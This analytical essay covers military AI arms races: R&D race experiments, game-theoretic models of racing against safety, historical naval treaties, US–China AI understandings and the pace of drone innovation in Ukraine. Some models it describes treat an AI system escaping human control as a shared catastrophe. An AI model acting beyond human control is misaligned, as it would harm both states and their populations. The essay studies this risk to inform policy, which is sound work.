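*Understanding perpetual R&D races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2010) reports a laboratory experiment in which people played several versions of an R&D race. The races had no fixed last round, research had uncertain results, and there were multiple prizes instead of one at the end. In theory, small changes to the numbers in such a game determine whether the players keep competing or one becomes an entrenched leader and total research falls.

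The participants' strategies varied much less than the theory predicted. The 2006 version of the study, *A Test of Perpetual R&D Races*, reports that one player tended to settle into the lead in three of the four treatments, the exception being a control. It also reports evidence that participants invested too much on average.

The players invested most when they were close together, which fits Rasmusen's model better than Hörner's. The 2008 version, *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races*, attributes this mostly to imperfect decisions, not to a wish to beat the other player. It reproduces the pattern by assuming that people usually choose better options over worse ones but sometimes make mistakes. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2014) also found in the laboratory that stronger competition increased research by firms that were level with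 each other.

These experiments are fairly good evidence that a race with no finish can die down because the follower stops trying. Tirpitz did something similar when he accepted a smaller German fleet. But in Hörner's model innovations add up, so a firm that is five behind must make five more than its rival to catch up. Huntington thought new weapons instead sent both sides back towards the start, as the Dreadnought had. If each important innovation does this, a leader can hardly become entrenched.

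Military AI has some of both features. Combat footage gives a cumulative advantage, because the side with more of it can train better recognition software. But a new jammer or kind of camouflage can make part of that software useless within weeks. An entrenched lead is therefore more likely in data and computing power than in any particular drone.

### Safety when nobody can win

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an endless race in which, unlike in Hörner's model, firms can have an accident. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop their technology, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate, slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

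If the risk is low, both firms race forever. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can slow down to the pace of safety research. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Suppose that profits grow by 4 percent a year when both firms race, safety research moves at half of full speed, and the risk is constant once capabilities are ahead of safety. The model implies that both firms would be better off slowing down if the risk of disaster were above 2 percent a year. They may still race above that level, because a firm that pulls ahead keeps the extra profit while its rival suffers some of the harm.

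In another of Fudenberg and Koh's models, danger itself can end the race. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) assumes that a firm which stops cannot start again and that the risk disappears once both have stopped. If each firm can see at once that the other has stopped, the race ends before the technology passes a certain level. In one example, rivalry raises the stopping level from about 1.0, when the firms split the market evenly whatever they do, to about 3.5, when market share depends moderately on who is ahead. Disasters are more than twice as likely per unit of time at the higher level. If the firms learn of a stop slowly enough, racing forever can become an equilibrium again.

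The assumption that a disaster would harm every side is reasonable for an AI that nobody can control. It fits a faulty drone badly, because software that mistakes a friendly truck for an enemy tank harms the side that uses it. That side has its own reason to test the drone, whatever its rival does, but less reason to worry about mistakes that kill civilians on the other side of the front. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar problem for companies, which do not bear the full consequences when their AI harms third parties.

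Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people trade safety for speed. They analysed the choices of 338 participants, who played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also had a higher immediate payoff, but they increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. That chance could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

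The experiment did not confirm its main hypotheses. People chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the most reliable was that people became more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. The odds rose by a factor of about 1.8 or 1.9 in the fullest analyses.

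The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made people more cautious if both players had just chosen the safe option, but this result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Being ahead does not seem to have had the same effect on people who had just made an unsafe choice. Since the researchers found these patterns after their planned tests had failed, someone should repeat the experiment before governments rely on the results. Still, the experiment gives some reason to think that a military which believes its rival is skipping tests will skip more of its own.

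### What a temporary lead is worth

In a race without a finish, the prize is a lead that somebody will eventually take away. Suppose a lead is worth r a year to the state that holds it. The state loses it for good at a rate of λ a year, so the lead lasts 1/λ years on average. The state also values future benefits less than present ones, at a discount rate of ρ. The lead is then worth

r/(ρ + λ)

With r = 10 and ρ = 0.05, a lead that lasts ten years on average (λ = 0.1) is worth about 67, while one that lasts six months (λ = 2) is worth about 5.

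Faster innovation can intensify a race even though it makes each lead less valuable, because the rivals compete for leads more often. Suppose they spend half the value of the lead on each contest. If leads last ten years, they spend about 33 units once a decade, or 3.3 a year. If leads last six months, they spend about 2.4 units twice a year, or 4.9 a year. Their yearly spending rises by almost half, even though each lead is worth less than a tenth as much.

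The result reverses if every new generation of a weapon costs 6 to develop. A lead worth 67 would justify that expense but a lead worth 5 would not, so the rivals would innovate less and leads would last longer. Software makes new versions cheap, so the first calculation probably fits drone guidance better and the second fits aircraft. The formula also leaves out the fear of being behind, which may make a state pay more than the lead is worth.

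When a lead is short, testing seems to use up much of it. Suppose an untested system has a 20 percent chance of failing so badly that the lead becomes worthless. Three months of tests would remove that risk, but the rival would keep working in the meantime.

| Average length of lead | Expected value without tests | Expected value after tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 53 | 64 |
| Six months | 3.9 | 2.9 |

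A government that cared only about the value of its lead would test in a slow race and skip the tests in a fast one, because the tests cost about the same in both but the lead they protect is worth far less in the fast race. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models AI development as a series of safe or unsafe rounds, likewise concludes that regulators need to know the time-scale of the race before they choose rules.

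The calculation changes if the harm from a failure outlasts the lead. A crash that kills 19 people is just as bad if the aircraft would have been outdated in six months. A state that counted those deaths might run the tests even in a very fast race.

### Testing in armed forces

Schedule pressure had cut most of the V-22 Osprey's planned airflow tests before the crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, four crashes during the aircraft's development killed 30 American service members in all, but the Pentagon continued the program.

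Officials did not knowingly accept 30 deaths to get the aircraft. Nobody knows a new machine's accident rate before testing it, so a manager who cuts tests also loses the information needed to judge whether the cuts were reasonable. Scharre adds that institutions under pressure may distort their own view of the risk. Others have explained the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger in the same way.

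Even a slow bureaucracy can start producing a weapon before testing it. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from an idea to its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Frank Kendall later called that decision "acquisition malpractice" while he was the Pentagon's chief buyer.

AI makes testing harder because a program trained on examples may fail in ways its makers did not foresee. In 2019 the research organisation RAND reviewed the Pentagon's methods for testing AI and found them "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety of AI applications", particularly for systems on which people's safety depended. The Pentagon has since adopted new testing policies, beginning with a memorandum on responsible AI in 2021.

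Armed forces also accept more accidents than most companies could. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the services. But commanders want weapons that work, and military equipment often has to meet tougher standards than its civilian equivalents. Scharre thinks this concern for reliability could keep the risk tolerable if there were no race.

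The danger may be greatest when a military assumes that its rivals are less careful. An American commission on AI and national security predicted that Russia and China would probably test their systems less rigorously than the United States, and recommended stricter American testing in response. But a government could just as easily respond to the same prediction by hurrying, as participants in the laboratory did when their opponents took risks.

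### Where models of firms fail to fit states

The finding that a follower with no hope of winning drops out applies better to a race for one prize than to a state's efforts to defend itself. A company that cannot win a patent can put its money into something else, but a state that falls behind its neighbour still faces the same neighbour. It may settle for second place if it thinks it can defend itself there, but it is unlikely to stop arming altogether.

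The loser of a patent race also has to accept the result, whereas a state that is losing an arms race can bomb its rival's laboratory. Emery-Xu and his co-authors acknowledge that a state may attack to prevent a shift in power, but they study accidents and leave war out of their model. A large lead makes everyone safer in a model without war, but it could be the most dangerous situation when the loser has missiles.

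Enmity between states may also exceed the range in the models. Armstrong and his co-authors considered enmity only up to 1, the point at which a competitor considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. They noted that some competitors might prefer a disaster to a rival's success, but did not analyse that case. Some governments at war might well have that preference.

Other differences make states look safer than firms. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm loses only its profits in a disaster. They note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firm also cared about the harm to society. Government officials live among the people a disaster would kill, and most governments would care about more than lost revenue. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China, though they built both models around firms.

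Hörner's model assumes that both players know the gap between them, which is the hardest assumption to carry over to military AI. Companies learn from their sales whether customers prefer a rival's product, but the United States and China can only guess at each other's military software. In the model, if one firm is behind, the other must be ahead. Two governments that cannot see the gap may both believe they are behind and spend as though they had to catch up.

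## Can restraint hold in a race that does not end?

Two governments that each believe they are behind are unlikely to agree to stop. A more general argument holds that no restraint agreement can last in a race without an endpoint, however well the two sides know each other's forces. It has four steps:

1. An agreed limit needs a level of arms at which both sides can stop.
2. If the weapons never reach saturation, more or better ones always make a state safer, so there is no such level.
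3. A freeze therefore only fixes who is ahead on the day it begins.
4. The side that is behind refuses to stay there, and the side that is ahead fears that its rival will overtake it.

This argument applies even if everyone is honest and rational, which makes it more serious than a complaint about cheating. Its weakness is the assumption that rivals stop only when they have enough.

### Limits without saturation

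A state that wants more weapons can still accept a limit if it would rather both sides keep the limit than both go on racing. Argentina and Chile signed their pacts of 1902 because they were running out of money, not because they had enough warships.

Many restraint agreements, such as rules on how weapons are used, do not limit the level of arms. Germany and Britain were both enlarging their bomber forces when the Second World War began, yet for a time they attacked only military targets and spared each other's cities. According to Lamberth and Scharre, Hitler held back because he feared that Britain would retaliate, not because of international law. In August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the restraint ended when Hitler launched the Blitz.

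Lamberth and Scharre also cite James Morrow's study of violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between 1900 and 1991. Morrow found that states complied mainly when their opponents did, and that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. "Unilateral restraint is rare," he concluded. Fear of retaliation can therefore hold back two states that are still arming, but a single navigational error can end the arrangement. Restraint may be harder to sustain with weapons that may choose the wrong target without anyone's orders.

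When an agreement needs a numerical limit, zero is often the easiest. Complete bans have generally held better in wartime than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances, partly because everyone understands them. In the 1990s states banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies relied on them. Engineers have kept improving lasers for other purposes, but the ban has held so far.

An endpoint does not guarantee a limit either. The United States and Russia each have more nuclear weapons than they need to deter an attack, so they could stop at many different levels. Yet New START expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) names two main obstacles to extending it: Russia's war in Ukraine, and American doubts about whether the US arsenal was large enough now that China was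 expanding its own.

Part of the argument still holds despite these cases. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable. Most states have renounced chemical weapons, while the nuclear powers have kept nuclear weapons, which are far more horrible but also far more useful to them. If military AI keeps getting more useful, states will be less and less willing to give it up entirely, though they might still give up uses that gain them little.

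### Freezes and who proposes them

Offers to freeze an arms race have often come from the side that was ahead, as the argument implies. Huntington gives several examples. In 1899 Russia, which had the largest army in Europe, proposed that no country increase its military budget for five years. Between 1912 and 1914 Winston Churchill, then head of the British navy, repeatedly suggested that Britain and Germany pause building warships. Germany had believed that Britain, in its earlier offers, was trying to get "naval competition to cease at the moment of its own greatest preponderance". In 1936 the United States readily agreed to start no new large cruisers for six years, because it had already started building all the ones it was allowed.

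In Huntington's judgement, weaker states make proposals about as often, but they ask for parity, or argue that large armaments are evil in themselves and that everyone should cut down to the same low level. He thought that most proposals of either kind were simply manoeuvres in the race. The Soviet Union took this view of the American plan for nuclear disarmament after the Second World War, describing the plan as a device to keep the Soviets from getting a bomb.

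These cases do not fit the argument perfectly. Russia had the most soldiers in 1899 but was less able than its rivals to pay for them. Its financial trouble was largely why the Tsar called the conference at The Hague where his government made the offer.

The German delegates objected that a freeze would not keep the relative strength of Germany and Russia constant. Russia already had all the men it needed, and it could spend the five years of the freeze building railways to its western border, which would threaten Germany more than extra soldiers would. A freeze covers only what it lists, so a state may refuse one because too much of the arms race would continue.

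A state that rejects a freeze may still accept its position in practice. Germany turned down Churchill's proposed naval holiday and would not promise to keep its fleet smaller than Britain's, but Tirpitz accepted a smaller fleet in those same years.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the leading naval powers agreed on a ratio for a weapon that had no saturation level, contrary to the argument that they cannot. The Washington Naval Treaty gave the United States and Britain equal strength in capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Japan, the weaker side, signed even though it was allowed only three-fifths as much.

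Huntington offers several explanations. The treaty was part of a wider settlement in East Asia, which ended the alliance between Britain and Japan and, for a while, settled their disputes with the United States over China. He thought that a state that gives up more than its rival in an arms agreement has to gain something in another dispute. The treaty also covered only one type of ship, so each government could predict fairly well how it would affect the balance. And many people, particularly in the United States, believed that existing battleships were obsolete and that the type had passed its peak. Britain and Germany similarly agreed on the relative size of their navies in 1935, after air power had become more important to both.

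The treaty shifted the competition to cruisers, which are smaller and faster warships. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit their number. Britain and the United States kept competing in cruisers until the London Treaty of 1930.

Cruisers fit poorly with the argument that an arms race is hard to limit when it has no endpoint. Britain decided how many capital ships it needed by looking at its rivals' fleets, but it claimed to need a certain number of cruisers to protect its empire, however many other countries had. If a limit requires a level at which a state is content, cruisers should have been easier to limit than capital ships, yet the agreement on cruisers came eight years later. A government that thinks it knows exactly how much it needs may refuse to accept less.

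Japan abandoned the arrangement in 1934. Huntington blames the groups that had taken control of the country rather than the ratio, since earlier Japanese leaders had tolerated it. The treaty had lasted 12 years by then, and he considers any disarmament agreement a success if it stays in force for five years. This modest standard is sensible for a race without an endpoint, because a limit can save money and reduce danger while it lasts.

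Huntington advised governments to limit the number of weapons and leave their quality alone, because a government can control its purchases more easily than the course of science. This advice is harder to apply to military AI, where rivals compete mostly over quality.

### The fear that China would cheat

In the current American debate, opposition to a limit comes from people who believe the United States is ahead. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, give two reasons why China would want an agreement on AI. They think China intends to cheat, expecting that the United States would enforce a treaty against its own companies while the Chinese Communist Party would ignore it. They also think China is behind in advanced models and the chips that run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down.

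They want the United States to go as fast as possible and to keep chips, chip-making equipment, cloud computing and skilled people away from China and its partners. This would not require China's consent.

Dodge and Hochberg's case depends much more on the risk of cheating than on the race having no endpoint. If China kept to a freeze, the United States would stay ahead while it lasted. Without a freeze, the US lead may shrink, because estimates they cite give the West's control over the key inputs a half-life of five to ten years. A leader in that position ought to want a freeze, as Britain did in 1912, if it could verify that the other side was complying.

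The historical evidence they offer is mixed. Germany violated the Treaty of Versailles, but the other parties knew about it and lacked the will to respond, so better inspections would not have helped. They also cite a long record of Soviet and Russian violations. Their evidence on China comes mostly from trade. A country that ignores trade rules gives others reason to distrust it, but it may behave differently when the penalty for cheating is an arms race it would rather avoid.

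Dodge and Hochberg consider it almost impossible to verify an AI agreement, because the same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email campaign with no change that an inspector could count. (They disclose that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote this part of the article.) But the policy they prefer also depends on catching people who evade controls. They report that Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and that at least eleven Chinese entities had sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. The United States would have to stop such evasion without any promise of restraint from China.

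China would probably take part in an agreement only as far as it served Chinese interests. The same is true of most states, including the United States, so any agreement worth having must give each side a selfish reason to keep it.

### What China and the United States have agreed

China publicly calls for states to cooperate to limit the dangers of AI. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) quotes a 2021 Chinese position paper which warned that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation, escalate conflicts and damage the strategic balance. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg regard as an attempt to write the rules in China's favour. President Xi Jinping called for cooperation on AI safety again in November 2026, while President Trump rejected global regulation, according to Euronews'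 *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

These statements cannot show whether China would comply, because a government that planned to cheat could make them too. China could also sincerely fear an accident and still want to win the race, and its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development".

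The two governments have nevertheless reached some understandings. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. According to the American account that Lonergan quotes, Trump and Xi then agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and a regular dialogue on "Super Intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, though the summit produced no major breakthrough.

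Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how this will work.

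As it stands, the Shenzhen understanding would be hard to break, because even a fully autonomous weapon has a person who decides to switch it on. A government could therefore say that a human was involved in almost any attack. Lonergan, writing two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, judged that the September measures were not arms control. They do not slow either country's work, change the balance between them or include any means of verification. She prefers to think of them as confidence-building measures, like the ones the United States and the Soviet Union used to avoid accidental escalation.

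Such measures could still matter a great deal in a crisis. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a warning from members of a dialogue between experts from the two countries. They said that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. A working channel would give the other government a chance to explain.

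Dodge and Hochberg's main claim therefore remains untested. Neither country has given up a weapon or a line of research for the other's sake, so neither has had much to gain by cheating. But they have found some promises about military AI that both are willing to make while they compete.

### Why an open future can help

Game theory suggests that the lack of an endpoint can make restraint easier. Suppose two states have agreed on a limit, and each year each state either keeps it or secretly breaks it. If both keep it, each gets a payoff of R for the year. If both break it, each gets a smaller payoff, P. If only one breaks it, that state gets T, which is larger than R, and its rival gets less than P. In this prisoner's dilemma, a state does better in any single year by cheating, whatever its rival does, although both are better off if both keep the limit than if both break it.

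Now suppose both sides know the contest will end after ten years. In the tenth year, neither has any future cooperation to lose, so both will cheat. In the ninth year, they know the agreement will fail in the tenth whatever they do, so they have no reason to keep it in the ninth either. The same reasoning applies to the eighth year and every earlier year. If both sides think this far ahead, the agreement fails in the first year.

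This reasoning starts from a known last year, so it doesn't apply when there isn't one. Each state can threaten to abandon the limit permanently if it catches the other cheating, and there will always be later years in which that would hurt. Whether the threat is strong enough depends on how much states care about the future and how soon they would discover a violation.

Let δ be the value today of a payoff of 1 a year from now. At δ = 0.9, states care about next year nine-tenths as much as about this one. A state that always keeps the limit gets R every year, which is worth

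R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ)

If its rival takes L years to discover cheating, a cheater gets T for L years and P in every year after that. This is worth

[T(1 − δ^L) + Pδ^L]/(1 − δ)

Keeping the limit is at least as good as cheating if R ≥ T − δ^L(T − P), which can be rearranged as

δ^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The longer the detection lag L, the smaller the left side becomes and the harder the condition is to meet. If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right side is 2/4, or 0.5. At δ = 0.9, the left side is 0.53 for a lag of six years and 0.48 for a lag of seven, so restraint can survive if the states would discover cheating within six years.

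If cheating is worth much more, rivals have to discover it much sooner. With T = 20, the right side of the condition is 17/19, or about 0.89. A one-year lag in discovery only just meets the condition, and a two-year lag does not.

The result assumes that a cheater's advantage ends when its rival finds out. Suppose instead that the cheater keeps part of its lead and gets 2 a year afterwards rather than 1. With T back at 5, the longest lag that restraint can survive falls from six years to three. If the cheater gets 3 or more, the threat is useless, because the cheater would be no worse off after being found out than if it had kept the agreement.

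If Huntington was right that a lead in quality never lasts, cheating is less dangerous in a race without an endpoint, because a state that cheats its way to a better drone will hold the advantage only for a time. Letting a rival cheat its way to a lasting lead would be much more dangerous.

An open future makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each state expects the other to cheat, both will cheat, and mutual cheating can last as long as restraint. If the penalty for a violation is to abandon the agreement forever, a false alarm would end restraint between two states that had both complied, much as the lost bombers did in 1940. Real governments would probably want a milder response to a doubtful violation, though it would also deter less.

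### Belief in a near endpoint

Restraint can be harder to sustain when states believe the race will end soon than when they believe it will never end. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance each year of a decisive breakthrough, after which it no longer matters who kept the agreement. A threat to punish a cheater next year then matters only if the breakthrough has not happened by that time, which has a probability of 0.7. In effect, the discount factor δ falls from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63.

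| Gain from cheating (T) | Chance of breakthrough each year | Effective δ | Longest detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 0.9 | 6.6 years |
| 20 | None | 0.9 | 1.1 years |
| 5 | 30% | 0.63 | 1.5 years |
| 20 | 30% | 0.63 | 0.2 years |

In the last row, the states would have to discover a violation within about three months. The prospect of a breakthrough has this effect even if its date is uncertain, as long as it lowers the chance that a cheater would later be punished.

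The condition must hold for each side. If American leaders expect superintelligence to settle the contest within a few years and Chinese leaders do not, the agreement is only as strong as the American interest in keeping it. China would also have a reason to doubt American compliance, even if it had no wish to cheat. An American government that wanted China's trust would do better not to announce that the first country to reach superintelligence will win everything.

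The calculation assumes that the chance of a breakthrough is the same whatever the states do. An agreement that limited the research itself could make a breakthrough less likely, and so give both sides more to lose in the long run by cheating. But if cheating greatly improved a state's own chance of making the breakthrough, the temptation to cheat would be even stronger than the table suggests.

### When states care only about their lead

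So far both states have been better off under the limit than in the race. That may not be so if each cares only about its strength relative to the other. Any gain for one is then an equal loss for the other. The rivals are level whether both keep the limit or both break it, so R equals P, and the right side of the condition becomes 1. Since δ is less than 1, no detection lag is short enough for restraint to hold.

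If a state wants only to be ahead of its rival, it can gain from a limit only what the rival loses. This is the most convincing form of the argument that restraint is hard to sustain in a race with no endpoint.

Even fierce rivals usually want other things too. Racing costs money and can be dangerous, and both sides avoid these losses if they stop. Let c be what each state saves in a year by not racing, counting both the money and the danger. If being level is worth 0, then R = 0 and P = −c, and the condition becomes

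δ^L ≥ T/(T + c)

With T = 5 and δ = 0.9, restraint survives only if the states discover cheating within 6.6 years when c is 5, 1.7 years when c is 1, and about four and a half months when c is 0.2.

Huntington thought that the wish to save money was the most powerful motive for limiting arms before nuclear weapons existed. Germany did not feel that pressure when Russia proposed its freeze in 1899, and a German delegate told the conference that the German people were "not crushed beneath the weight of expenditures and taxes". In military AI, the wish to save money is likely to be a stronger motive for limiting expensive data centres and fleets of drones than for limiting cheap guidance software.

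Shared danger may be a better basis for agreement. That would explain why the clearest promise China and the United States have made on military AI is about nuclear weapons. Neither side gives up much of an advantage by keeping a person in charge of nuclear launches, and a mistake could destroy both. Perry World House sees more potential for agreements on issues involving both AI and nuclear weapons than in other areas of either field.

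### A moratorium out of self-interest

Two states might stop racing without any threat of punishment if the danger is large enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race to superintelligence or pause. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe.

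In the model, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, which reduces both states' payoffs by C. In earlier models, a disaster was no worse than losing to a bitter enemy. Roussel and colleagues let C be larger than 1, because the end of civilisation would be worse than losing the race.

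If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)] × q − 1

Here e is the mathematical constant. The chance that a racing winner keeps control is s, or 0.85, and q is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. The last term, σ, measures how uncertain the technology is. When σ is small, the more capable state almost always wins. A second formula gives the higher value of C at which a state should pause even if its rival races. Together the formulas give these results:

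| Situation | Both race | In between | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9: depends on trust | C above 8.9 |
| Level rivals, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2: depends on trust | C above 2.2 |
| Level rivals, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9: depends on trust | C above 5.9 |
| One side ahead by 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.4 | 1.4 to 3.6: leader pauses, laggard races | C above 3.6 |

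Where the outcome depends on trust, each state would pause if it expected the other to pause, and race otherwise. The last row shows the outcome Dodge and Hochberg fear, in which a careful leader stops and its rival overtakes it. In the model, this happens because the laggard does not think the danger is great enough to give up its chance of winning. The outcome would disappear if the laggard came to fear a disaster enough.

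The model also assumes a 15 percent risk, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. In one of these surveys, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Such surveys record opinions about something that has never happened. If the risk is 5 percent, a pause between evenly matched rivals becomes possible at a C of about 2.9 instead of 1.6. The result is therefore not very sensitive to the exact figure, partly because in this model a state that takes fewer risks also gains less speed.

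A more important assumption is that pausing removes the risk completely. When both states pause, one of them still wins the race and gets the full prize safely. The model's "moratorium" is therefore closer to a promise to develop superintelligence carefully than to a promise not to build it. Leaders who doubted that superintelligence could ever be made safe would have to compare racing with never getting the prize. The game is also played only once, so neither state can break its promise and hope that the other takes years to notice.

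Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium seems limited now, but they think it is growing because people increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite open letters by researchers, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the international summits that began that year. This evidence shows that the public and many experts are worried, but the model depends on what governments believe, and the American government has changed its emphasis. Dodge and Hochberg quote Vice President JD Vance telling a summit in Paris in February 2025 that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety.

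Fear of a common disaster would do little to make China and the United States limit the drones that armies are buying now, since a faulty drone does not endanger both countries. They have more to gain from limiting machines that could start a fight neither government ordered, since both would then have to fight it.

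## How fast innovation undoes agreed limits

Even when rivals both want to limit a weapon, they have to define it in the agreement, and engineers may change it before the agreement enters into force. In Ukraine, both armies now replace drones and jammers within months, while most arms treaties have taken years to negotiate. Limits on slow-changing weapons have often failed too, so a failed limit is not proof that fast innovation makes arms control impossible.

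### Drones and jammers in Ukraine

An innovation cycle is the time between one fielded version of a system or countermeasure and the version that makes it outdated. Estimates for the war in Ukraine range from days to six months, largely because people count different things.

Schwennesen, Hardy and Remler (2026), in *Speed and Risk*, put the average at six months. They also repeat a claim by Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Industries, that Ukrainian firms improve their drones every week while European firms need three to five years to certify even a small upgrade. Yakovenko was answering a German arms executive who had compared Ukrainian drone development to playing with Lego, so he probably chose a flattering figure. In an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, David Axe cites the drone specialist Samuel Bendett, who estimated in mid-2025 that new drones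 and new defences appeared every two weeks to three months. Zagorodnyuk speaks of months, weeks and sometimes days.

A pilot can change a route or a radio frequency very quickly, but a new kind of drone takes longer to develop. Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general who visited Ukraine in October 2025, writes in CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* that a new way of getting long-range drones past Russian air defences may stop working after a week or two. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of front-line drones between 2022 and 2025 into eight phases, or about one every six months.

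In the war in Ukraine, each side has had to keep adapting to the other's drones and jammers. In spring 2022 Ukrainian soldiers used commercial quadcopters to spot Russian columns, and Russia responded with truck-mounted jammers. By autumn the Ukrainians had added signal amplifiers and remote antennas. In early 2023 armies began using FPV drones to strike targets directly, and during that year jammers became small enough for one soldier to carry. Drones that receive commands through a thin optical cable, which leaves no radio signal to jam, appeared in 2024. By 2025 some drones could use AI to pick up a target.

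Drone developers responded to jamming in two very different ways. One was to build AI-enabled drones, which can finish an attack after losing contact with the pilot. Sweijs, Tenenbaum and Feldhusen (2026), in *Lessons from the Jungle for the Zoo*, name jamming as the main reason for developing them. The other was to build fibre-optic drones, which keep the pilot in control throughout but have somewhat less range and manoeuvrability. A diplomat trying to regulate drones in 2023 would have struggled to predict whether the next model would need its pilot less.

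### Computing power and the Pentagon's deadlines

Sales of AI computing power are also growing fast. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. At the current rate, quarterly sales double about every nine months and grow slightly more than sixfold in two years.

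Measured growth depends considerably on the unit used. In November, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put yearly growth at 4.6-fold for capacity to run AI agents and 2.6-fold for computing capacity.

More computing capacity does not bring a proportional increase in military capability. Most of the new chips serve civilian customers, and a drone that homes in on a truck needs only a small onboard computer. An army with six times as many chips would not be six times as hard to defeat, because it would still need explosives, trained crews and reliable communications. The figures measure how quickly developers can get the computing capacity to train and run larger models, but not what armed forces do with it.

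The United States has told its armed forces to keep up with the pace of commercial AI. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026) that describes military AI as "a race for the foreseeable future". The strategy sets no level of capability at which the race would end. Hegseth ordered officials to make the latest AI models available within 30 days of their public release, and to treat a supplier's ability to meet that deadline as a main criterion for buying models. He also started seven projects, on subjects such as drone swarms and AI agents for planning attacks, with first demonstrations due within six months. One of the projects is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

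In his memorandum, Hegseth lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to fast deployment and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. He also tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI systems that don't fully do what their users intend. A government with this policy is unlikely to welcome an international rule that adds another round of review.

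The department has so far missed its own 30-day target in the cases with published dates. Military users got Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro eight weeks after commercial customers, according to a Google executive quoted in Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). Work on a version of ChatGPT for sensitive but unclassified material began in February 2026. An OpenAI official expected it in early July, but it arrived at the end of August, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). ExecutiveGov reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has said security authorisation can take up to two years, by which time a model may be out of date.

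Once officials have approved a tool, however, its use can spread very fast. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, Harper (2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. By September 2026, 1.7 million people had used the department's new platform. Most of this use is office work, such as drafting documents, so it is weak evidence about weapons. But the official also said the department would extend the most advanced models to its secret and top-secret networks.

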